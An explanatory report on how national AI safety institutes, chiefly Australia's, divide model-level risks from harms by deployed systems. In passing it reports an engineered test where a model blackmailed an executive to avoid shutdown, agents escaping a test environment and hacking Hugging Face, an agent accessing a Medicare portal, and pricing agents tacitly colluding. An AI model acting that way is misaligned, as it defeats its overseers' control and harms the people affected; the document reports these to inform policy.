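# How national AI safety institutes divide model-level risks from harms caused by deployed systems

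## What national AI safety institutes are and what "upstream" and "downstream" mean

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence, usually without the power to make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including those of Japan and Australia, have since followed. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time.

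Dealing with harm from AI products in everyday use is mostly the job of sector regulators, many of them much older than the safety institutes. Each has legal powers over one field, such as medicines, consumer protection, privacy or online safety. In December 2025 Australia wrote this split into the mission of its new institute, using the terms "upstream AI risks" and "downstream AI harms". Whether the split protects people depends a good deal on whether testing bodies share what they know about a model with the regulators handling complaints about products built on it, and whether those regulators share what they know in return. Chatbots that damage a user's mental health are a hard case, because a general-purpose chatbot (one not sold for therapy or any other single use) may not clearly fall under any one regulator.

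### Where the institutes came from

All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces the origin of these institutes to April 2023, when the UK government set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

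The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, explains why a state would test AI models. Developers ran their own safety tests, but these followed no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also bear on national security and need sensitive knowledge that companies do not have. The institute would therefore test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

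Its planned scope included effects on ordinary users, despite the emphasis on frontier AI. Early tests were to cover four areas: capabilities that could help a criminal or an attacker, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. Under effects on society, the government listed psychological impacts, manipulation, privacy harms and biased outputs. It expected to study some of these after release, using usage data and incident reports (notices to a public body that an AI system has caused harm or behaved dangerously), so the original design did not limit the institute to testing models before release.

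The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Canada and South Korea founded theirs in November 2024 and France in January 2025. Australia announced its own in November 2025. The British and American institutes have since changed their names and, to some degree, their purposes.

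### What they have in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, published in October 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, compares the British, American and Japanese institutes, which it calls the "first wave". It finds that all three are technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. None is responsible for every AI issue in its country, so a faulty program for screening job applicants, for example, would normally be someone else's responsibility.

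An institute can't compel developers to have their models tested, so it relies on access agreements, in which a developer lets it test a model, often before release. CSIS reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, said in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to such tests. These commitments are voluntary, so a company can withdraw at any time.

Safety evaluations are at the centre of the work. These are tests of how a system behaves and what it can do in dangerous areas such as hacking or chemical and biological weapons. IAPS sorts the institutes' activity into three functions:

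- research, which is mostly empirical and aims to improve the tests and the science under them;
- standards, meaning guidelines and procedures for industry and government, fairly light-touch in Japan and the US;
- cooperation, both between government and industry at home and with other countries.

The European Union is the exception because its AI Office, whose safety unit does the work of an institute, is primarily a regulator. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act. The office also has legal guarantees of access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack.

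IAPS reports that critics of the first-wave institutes worry that they specialise too narrowly and neglect matters such as fairness and bias, that they duplicate existing standards bodies, and that closeness to industry could compromise their impartiality. CSIS points out that the institutes, unlike a developer's own safety team, have no financial stake in the models, which is a fair reply to the concern about impartiality. The charge of narrowness is harder to answer because a limited mandate is part of the design. A limited mandate does no damage if another body covers the remaining issues, but whether one does has to be checked country by country.

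CSIS also suggests that the institutes could grow into something like the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison holds mainly for testing, because the highway agency also writes binding vehicle standards and can order recalls, and no first-wave institute can do either.

An institute without a statutory basis is also easy to redirect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, notes that the British institute has no legislative basis and that a political rather than technical decision changed its scope within 15 months of its founding. The study recognizes a partial safeguard in Inspect, the testing software that the institute has published for anyone to use. Such software remains available after a change of mandate, but it gives nobody the authority to act on a bad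 result.

### The international network

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A member does not need a full institute of its own; Australia belonged for a year before announcing one.

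The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", and the stated purpose is now narrower than in some early descriptions. In 2024 *AI Safety Institutes* expected the network to monitor AI safety incidents around the world as well as share findings about models. By July 2026 the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) said the group had refocused on the science behind evaluations.

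The members compare methods and run joint tests. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists exercises on how countries test foundation models, how AI works across different languages, and whether AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) leak data or enable fraud and cyberattacks. The network's cohesion is open to dispute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". But the American centre hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and NIST (2026) said that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions. These accounts can both be true, since a government can discuss methods without taking part in joint tests.

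### From a trained model to an effect on a person

Exactly what an evaluator should test is an open question in the network. Several steps lie between training a model and any effect it has on a person, and different people control those steps.

A developer first trains a model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting it, then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The resulting model takes in text, images or sound and produces an output. Few people outside the industry use a model in this bare state. The developer or one of its customers puts it into a product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls the model the "core engine" and the AI system "the complete product built around it". The added parts include filters on inputs and outputs, sources of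 information the model can look up, and tools that let it act. Many chatbots also have a memory of earlier conversations and standing instructions that the user never sees. Once people are using the product, it is a deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, interface, safeguards and users. The user's own actions come next, followed by the effect on the user or somebody else.

The same weakness can look different from one step to the next. Language models sometimes make things up. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's illustration, a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact. A shop's customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the payment system could send out the wrong refund. The institute concludes that a strong score on a standard benchmark does not show that a model, or the product around it, is fit for use.

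A harm can also originate in training. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, gives the example of a model whose training data underrepresents some groups of people. The result may be a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities, who could be harmed in a clinic years after the model was trained.

### Two definitions and a confusion

*Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of Australia's National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines upstream AI risks as features of a model's abilities, or of how developers build and train models and systems, that can cause or worsen harm. It defines downstream AI harms as "the real-world effects people may experience when an AI system is used".

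The definitions pair a risk with a harm, so they don't sort every AI problem into one of two categories. An upstream risk is a possible source of harm that may never hurt anyone, though downstream harms often result from one. The upstream definition also covers how systems are built, not only models, so "upstream" and "model-level" overlap heavily but are not synonyms. For example, a badly designed memory feature in a chatbot is an upstream matter under the Australian definition, even if the underlying model is not at fault.

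Another difficulty is that people in the field use "downstream" in two senses. The first is about the supply chain. A start-up that pays for access to another firm's model and builds a wellbeing app on it is downstream of the developer. The EU's AI Act uses this sense in its term "downstream provider". The second sense is about cause and effect, and refers to what happens to people as a result. Australia's definition uses this second sense.

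A company's place in the supply chain does not always match the kind of risk involved. When a developer runs its own chatbot, there may be no downstream firm, but there can still be plenty of downstream harm. A start-up that retrains a model it bought, or removes its safeguards, is downstream in the supply chain but creates a new upstream risk. Mixed vocabulary has been a known problem for some time. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, argued that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use different terms, which hinders thorough evaluation.

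A single harm can have causes at every stage of the chain. In a hypothetical case, a man comes to believe that strangers are sending him coded messages. He tells a general-purpose chatbot, which agrees and helps him find more of them. Over several weeks, he stops taking his medication and loses his job.

| Step | What may have contributed | Place in Australia's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People rating trial answers preferred the agreeable ones | Upstream risk |
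| Model | It tends to go along with what a user believes | Upstream risk |
| Deployed system | Memory brings the belief back every day, and no safeguard picks up signs of illness | Upstream risk, through the way the system is built |
| User | He is alone, sleeps badly and talks to the chatbot for hours | In neither definition |
| Effect | He stops his medication and loses his job | Downstream harm |

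If any of the first four rows had been different, the outcome in the last row might not have happened. An institute with access to only the bare model could measure how readily the model agrees with false beliefs, but would learn nothing about the memory feature. A health or consumer regulator would start from the last row, most likely with a complaint from the man's family, and would have to work backwards through a product whose internals it may be unable to examine.

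## How Australia divides the work between its institute and its regulators

The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, a week after announcing the institute. The plan created no AI regulator. It kept existing agencies responsible for the harms they already handled and made the institute their technical adviser.

### The duties in the plan

The institute works on upstream risks itself. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the institute, tasks it with producing technical insights into new AI capabilities and their risks. The institute shares these insights across government and with other countries, and publishes safety research for industry and academics.

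The institute has a supporting role on downstream harms. It monitors and analyses harm, passes information to ministers and regulators so they can act together, and helps regulators make sure AI companies obey Australian law. Regulators and portfolio agencies (the departments and other bodies under each minister) remain responsible for finding, assessing and dealing with harm in their own fields. They also report any gaps in the law to the institute.

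| Function | Who performs it | Who can compel anything |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models and study upstream risks | The institute, with technical partners | Nobody under the plan; the institute has no statutory powers |
| Share technical findings with ministers, regulators and other countries | The institute | Nobody; the recipients are free to ignore the findings |
| Monitor downstream harms across the economy | The institute | Nobody under the plan; the institute can't demand data |
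| Support a coordinated response to harms | The institute | Nobody under the plan; the institute can't direct a regulator |
| Assess harms in one sector and act on them | Regulators and portfolio agencies | Regulators, within their own laws; the eSafety Commissioner, for example, enforces the Online Safety Act |
| Report gaps in the law | Regulators, to the institute | Nobody; the plan sets no deadline or penalty |
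| Change the law | Ministers and portfolio agencies propose, Parliament decides | Parliament |
| Give guidance to businesses and the public | The National AI Centre, a government body that helps industry adopt AI | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| Counter threats to national security | The Department of Home Affairs, intelligence agencies and police | These bodies, under existing law |

Outside national security, only the regulators that deal with deployed systems have legal powers. They can act against a company whose product breaks a law they enforce. If the institute finds that a model is dangerously good at hacking, it can tell the developer, other agencies and its foreign partners, but it cannot require them to act. The Australian Government (2026) confirmed in its April reply to a Senate inquiry on AI that the institute "will not be a regulator".

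The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned four teams for the institute, according to *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs it released under freedom-of-information law. One team would track both upstream risks and downstream harms, and another would run technical tests on advanced systems. An advisory team would work with agencies, outside experts and the intelligence community. A regulatory engagement team would receive and sort requests from public bodies and pass information in both directions. The testing team would therefore be the only one working purely on upstream matters.

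The February 2026 brief also gives the institute a job that is not in the plan's safety chapter, which is to track what regulators do about a risk and "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked". That comes close to a duty to find coverage gaps, meaning harms that no public body has both the duty and the means to detect and act on. But the institute can only ask regulators what they have done and can't require them to answer.

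The gap reports also have a weakness, because a regulator has to notice a gap before it can report one. Suppose the family of the man in the earlier example, whose chatbot reinforced his delusion, complains to a health regulator. The regulator might reply that the chatbot isn't a medical device. A consumer regulator might then find no misleading claim in how the company sold it. Both could be right about their own laws, and neither would necessarily see anything to report. Only the institute's own monitoring would then be left to catch the gap, and the institute has no public advice service through which such families might contact it.

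The plan promises regulators "independent advice" from the institute, but the institute is a branch of a policy division in a department whose minister is also responsible for growing the AI industry. Its advice may still be good, but its independence depends on departmental practice, and no statute protects it.

### Why the government dropped mandatory guardrails

The government had earlier proposed a stricter approach, with mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. According to Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, the guardrails would have placed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on the providers of AI systems and on organisations using them in high-impact settings. They came out of two and a half years of consultation, which had found existing laws inadequate. Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, led the work. The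 proposal lapsed after Tim Ayres replaced Husic in May 2025, and Fraser complains that the government gave almost no explanation.

The guardrails would have applied to providers as well as users of AI, so the upstream work in the table would have had at least some legal backing. It is hard to say how much, because a duty to be transparent about a system is much weaker than a power to stop its release.

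The government relies on existing law mainly because most of it is technology-neutral, meaning it applies whatever technology is involved. Rules on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and workplace safety already cover AI. A Treasury review found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for any others. The department adds that this approach is flexible and uses what regulators already know about their fields.

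Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, also argued that working through existing regulators is faster. "That is not fewer rules. That is faster rules", he said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech from July 2026. A regulator that already has a law and a staff can start at once, whereas a new AI act would take years to write and bring into force.

This argument is good where an existing law plainly fits. Cloning a voice to trick a pensioner out of their savings is fraud, and prosecutors don't need an AI act to charge it. The argument is much weaker where lawyers have to stretch a law to fit. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, point out that there are almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. Until courts decide some, companies and regulators are partly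 guessing how those laws apply. It is also difficult to hold anyone in particular responsible for a harm, because AI systems are complex, act with some autonomy and are hard to explain.

They also worry about coordination. They count at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory state and federal policies on the use of AI in government alone. Getting many agencies to take responsibility for AI would require money, commitment and more cooperation than they have seen in Australia so far.

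Updating the existing laws has been slow as well, so Charlton's "faster rules" are faster only where those laws don't need to change. Fraser gives the example of rules for automated decisions by government. A royal commission recommended them in July 2023, after the Robodebt scheme had used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Three years later the government was still working on them. A second round of privacy reform, on which the attorney-general had promised to consult in 2024, was also pending.

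Some critics think AI has changed too much for this approach. In the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compares the approach to regulating drones with road rules. She is concerned about AI agents, which can move money or make bookings without checking back with the user. In principle, a technology-neutral law covers an unlawful payment whether a person or an agent made it. The difficulty is deciding who is responsible for the agent, a problem Bello y Villarino and Fraser also raise.

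Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* quotes David Shoebridge, the Greens' spokesperson on digital rights, who called the institute a "toothless tiger" and accused the government of putting corporate profits ahead of community rights. He also said that the plan ignored a mental health crisis driven by AI algorithms. The description of the institute as toothless is accurate as far as its legal powers go. The plan's safety chapter doesn't include mental health or chatbots in its list of harms, although online safety and consumer law may cover some of these harms.

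Industry was happier with the plan. DIGI, which represents Meta, Google and TikTok among others, welcomed it for making the government's approach clear. Simon Kriss, the chief executive of Sovereign Australia AI, also approved, but like Shoebridge, he spoke of a toothless tiger. He feared that the institute would have little influence if Australia bought all its AI from overseas. His point is fair because the leading developers are abroad and their cooperation is voluntary, though his company has an interest in making it because it sells Australian AI.

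In November 2026, the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The proposal suggests ministers no longer think the existing regulators are enough.

### What the institute has done so far

The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. Charlton's July speech gave the fullest public account of the work under way.

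Charlton divided AI safety into "two horizons". The near-term horizon covers everyday matters, such as whether chatbots and games are safe for children, whether an AI medical device works, and whether employers use AI to spy on staff. Consumer protection and product regulation deal with these. The frontier horizon covers new kinds of risk, such as systems acting with little human oversight, the spread of knowledge about biological weapons, and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

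The horizons differ from the plan's split between upstream and downstream because they group problems by how soon and how familiar they are, rather than by cause and effect. Charlton put the power of chatbots to influence what millions of people believe on the frontier horizon, though in the plan's terms an effect on people is a downstream harm. A chatbot designed without any thought for children belongs to the near term, but its design is an upstream risk.

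Charlton warned against neglecting either horizon for the other, then spent most of the speech on the frontier. One example was a stress test by a leading AI company, in which a model managed a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton acknowledged that the test was an engineered simulation, but argued that the laboratory is the right place to find such behaviour before it appears elsewhere.

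**Model testing.** The department's briefs set a deadline of 30 April 2026 for the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house. Charlton said in July that the institute had begun testing them "with technical partners" in its first month of operations, but named no models and gave no results. Its technical partners include CSIRO (the national science agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security.

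It is unclear how early the institute gets to see a model. In an April memorandum with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the Australian Government (2026) agreed to technical exchanges on capabilities and risks. The memorandum contains no promise of access before release and has no legal effect. That month, member of parliament Kate Chaney complained in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the British institute had been able to test Anthropic's new Mythos model but Australia had not. She blamed the Australian institute's much smaller budget. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres defended the institute before a Senate committee in June, arguing that its features would be comparable to those of its peers.

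A similar memorandum with Microsoft deals more with ordinary users. Microsoft intends to work with the institute on overreliance, emotional dependency and how people behave with companion chatbots, with particular attention to young people (Australian Government, 2026). This is the institute's closest announced work to mental-health harm. The memorandum is also a statement of intent without legal effect.

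**Agreements with other institutes.** The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with the UK, signed on 25 May, to share information on new capabilities and how to test for them, and to do joint research. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* emphasises cyberattacks and mentions staff exchanges.

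The Canadian agreement is broader. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers research on testing across the whole life of an AI system, and on synthetic content such as deepfakes, which harm people directly. Charlton's speech dated both agreements to May, but the department had published the Canadian one on 5 March. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that it was signed at an AI summit in India. The two countries do not intend to share information about identifiable people under the agreement. That is sensible for privacy, but they would need a separate arrangement to share a detailed account of one person's injury.

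The Australian AI Safety Institute published its first study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, on 10 August 2026. It had commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The study starts from the premise that a group of AI agents can fail even when every agent in it is safe, and sorts the possible failures by who controls the agents.

Sometimes one organisation runs all the agents. In one public experiment of this kind, an agent invented a contact list, and another created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that somebody had lost the contents and tried to recover them, even though humans kept telling them there was no list. The organisation can reduce the risk of this happening by making agents exchange information in fixed formats, using several different models, and saving earlier states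 it can restore.

When agents belong to different organisations, their owners' interests may conflict. Two pricing agents can learn to follow each other's price rises without exchanging messages or being told to collude, and their customers pay more. The organisations could agree to pool monitoring data and halt trading when suspicious patterns appear. On the open internet, where no one is in charge, a malicious agent can pose as dozens of others that all vouch for it. The remedies there depend on shared systems for proving identity, which are not yet widely established.

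This work is both upstream and downstream, because the design of the agents and the links between them is an upstream matter under the plan's definition, while the overcharged customers suffer a downstream harm. The pricing example is hard to fit into Australia's division of labour, since a test of either agent alone could find nothing wrong and a regulator looking for an agreement between the two companies might not find one. The Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* presents the study to policymakers as a guide to such gaps and who could close them.

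The research also went out through one of the planned information channels. On the day it was published, Lauren Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026) presented it to businesses on behalf of the National AI Centre, which the department had chosen to pass on the institute's findings.

With support from the institute and British partners, CSIRO leads a project on how humans can oversee and check very capable AI systems at scale. Charlton expected results later in 2026. The institute also backs The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

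The joint international tests described earlier began before Australia had an institute. CSIRO, the Gradient Institute and others contributed to the test on languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The table below includes this work because the institute has taken it over.

| Published activity | Main subject | Classification |
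|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models with partners | Capabilities and risks of models | Upstream |
| International joint tests | Behaviour of models and agents under test | Upstream |
| UK agreement | Capabilities, test methods, cyberattacks | Upstream |
| Anthropic memorandum, safety clause | Capabilities and risks | Upstream |
| CSIRO alignment project | Human oversight of capable systems | Upstream |
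| Support for The Alignment Project | Alignment research | Upstream |
| Canadian agreement | Test methods, deepfakes | Both |
| Microsoft memorandum, safety clauses | Capabilities, emotional dependency | Both |
| Multi-agent report | Design of linked agents and effects of their failures | Both |
| Monitoring harms and supporting regulators | Effects of AI on people | Downstream |

Six of the ten activities are purely upstream and only one is purely downstream, so the public record leans clearly towards models and how to test them. This supports only limited conclusions, because the institute had been operating for only a few months and the count gives a clause in a memorandum the same weight as a research programme. Upstream work also produces reports and signed agreements that a government can announce, whereas a useful phone call to a regulator leaves no public trace. The planned teams,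 three of which deal at least partly with harms or regulators, suggest a more even split than the announcements do.

The institute's head, the philosopher and air force reservist Kate Conroy, told the July forum that it plans to address both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially those affecting the most marginalised and vulnerable people, according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). There is no reason to doubt the intention, but better evidence would be a published account of the harms the institute has found, or a gap in the law that a regulator reported to it and Parliament then closed.

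### Where the Office of AI fits

In a July 2026 speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI inside his own department. He described the government's response to AI up to then as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and said it now needed coordination. The office is to bring together the work of ministers across government and coordinate the design of a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in Parliament early in 2027.

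The standards, as Albanese described them, have little to do with either half of the institute's mission. They would regulate where companies build large data centres and the power and water these use, and would give artists and journalists control over the use of their work in training AI. Albanese also said the government did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia could then miss out on investment.

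The speech does not mention the AI Safety Institute, but the office will work closely with Ayres and Charlton, the ministers who oversee the institute. The two bodies appear to have different jobs. The office coordinates policy between ministers, and the institute supplies regulators with technical evidence. If the institute found that a new chatbot feature was making people ill, it could circulate the evidence, and the office could help settle which minister should respond. But the plan also gives the institute the job of supporting a coordinated response to harms, and nobody has explained where that job ends and the office's begins.

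Fraser finds the office's role, resources and powers unclear. A week after the speech, a group of ministers published a list of AI safety priorities, and Fraser could not tell whether the office would have any part in them. The priorities included a digital duty of care for online services, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing (setting prices based on what a seller knows about the buyer), and rules for automated government decisions. Fraser regards most of these as old policies that the government had made little progress on.

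Nearly everything on that list is downstream, and the work is spread across several ministers' portfolios. The office is currently better placed to hold ministers to such a list, because the institute, as a branch of the industry department, has little influence over officials who answer to the attorney-general or the communications minister. Fraser would give the institute more money, more independence, stronger powers and a clearer relationship with the office.

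## How other countries draw the line

Australia divides its institute's work between risks in a system's design and the harm to people that can result. Britain and the United States divide the work mainly by whether a risk concerns national security. Canada's institute funds a wide range of research. The universities and ministries behind the bodies in Singapore, Japan and India do much to shape them.

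| Body | Where it sits | Risks it studies | Work on deployed systems | Who can act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Some; it tests models before and after release | Developers if they choose, ministers, regulators |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST on paper, with staff reporting to the White House | Mostly national security | Little | Developers if they choose, the White House, security agencies |
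| Canada: Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | The federal industry department | Fake content, fraud, dangerous systems, some bias | Some, including a review of OpenAI's procedures | Ministers; a digital safety commission if Parliament creates it |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Testing of models, products and agents | Yes, in its testing guidance | The media regulator and other agencies |
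| Japan: AI Safety Institute | A secretariat serving several ministries | Evaluation methods and standards | Mainly through guidance to companies | Each ministry in its own field |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | A hub under the IT ministry, with partner institutions | Bias, deepfakes, privacy and other topics its partners take on | Mainly through tools its partners develop | The IT ministry and sector regulators |

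None of the six institutes can order a company to change a product, so the last column always lists another body. The risks they cover vary much more from one institute to another, and in Britain and the United States these have changed since the institutes began.

### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (December 2026), a story about models attacking a simulated company network, still used the new name.

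Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said AI systems had become clearly more capable over the previous 18 months in the areas that matter most to national security, and he thought the public expected a body like this one to concentrate on these risks.

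The letter added work as well as removing it. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. The institute would also still study whether the models themselves could be dangerous, and not only how people might misuse them, although the word "security" might seem to exclude the first subject.

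The government also made an economic argument for the changes. Kyle called them the next step in responsible AI development, "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025). In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

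Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some the government had promised to tackle through the institute. He was unsure whether anyone else now had a plan to address them. He cited scandals over biased automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought further scandals could turn the public against AI altogether. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the largest internet platforms would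 make decisions about training data without democratic debate.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected instead to the newly named institute's planned work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. AI Now saw this as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, where the models' own weaknesses to cyberattack could endanger national security. This objection would apply even if bias had stayed in the institute's remit.

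The government said its technology department already dealt with bias elsewhere. In his letter, Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Both are useful, but neither replaces a state laboratory that can examine a new frontier model before its public release. If a model gave worse medical answers to people who write in a regional dialect, a funding scheme might help someone invent a fix, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for finding the fault.

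The government was less convincing when it claimed that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth is partly right, because the original remit included crime and security. But the 2023 founding document also listed biased outputs and psychological impacts, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

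Britain therefore draws the line differently from Australia. Its institute covers harms that look like crimes or threats to the state, whether they are upstream or downstream. It includes fraud, a downstream harm that people suffer when somebody uses an AI system, but excludes bias, which is an upstream risk because it often begins in training.

Such a rule neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes harm to mental health, which is rarely a crime and hardly ever a threat to the state. Kyle's letter excluded bias by name, but not mental health. After the renaming, the institute continued to study emotional reliance on AI and AI's influence on people. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, included a survey in which a third of British respondents said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. Its researchers have also run experiments on how far conversation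 with a chatbot can shift a person's political views. This work depends more on the institute's own choice of projects than on any clear instruction from ministers, so a later minister could end it with another letter.

Who would act on such findings is a separate problem. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough notes that ministers had not used this power by October. They have moved faster on agents. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, including one in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face, the government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability". Computer Weekly, a trade publication, compared it to first responders for cyberattacks. It would not suit a family reporting that a chatbot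 had fed a relative's delusions.

### The American centre and its two new names

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's announcement, he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping systems secure. FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, found that the centre's main job seemed more or less the same. It would still evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI systems and be the industry's main contact in government.

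By October 2026 the US centre at NIST had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its mandate had barely changed. The 2025 announcement described testing and research to harness and secure "commercial AI systems", and NIST's CAISSI page now has nearly the same sentence, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The centre still writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers.

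The centre's practical work gives the word "security" a more definite meaning. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its first benchmark with the company Scale AI is a set of 600 chemistry questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale asked which area related to national security it should begin with, and the government picked chemistry. He added that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Nothing technical, then, prevents the centre from commissioning a test of how chatbots respond to a user in a mental health crisis, if it wanted one.

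The centre is formally part of NIST, an agency known for careful measurement at some distance from politics, but the White House has taken over much of its direction. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited the White House's science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described staff as already reporting to the White House and said this had raised concerns about their independence.

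The centre also lacked a permanent head. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months in the post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

Because the American centre is close to the White House, its warning about a dangerous model can reach people with real authority in an afternoon. But a testing body is useful to the rest of government and the public largely because they can read its results, and the centre's results have become harder to obtain. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). His letter came just after an executive order of 2 June that also gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to ABC News,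 the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

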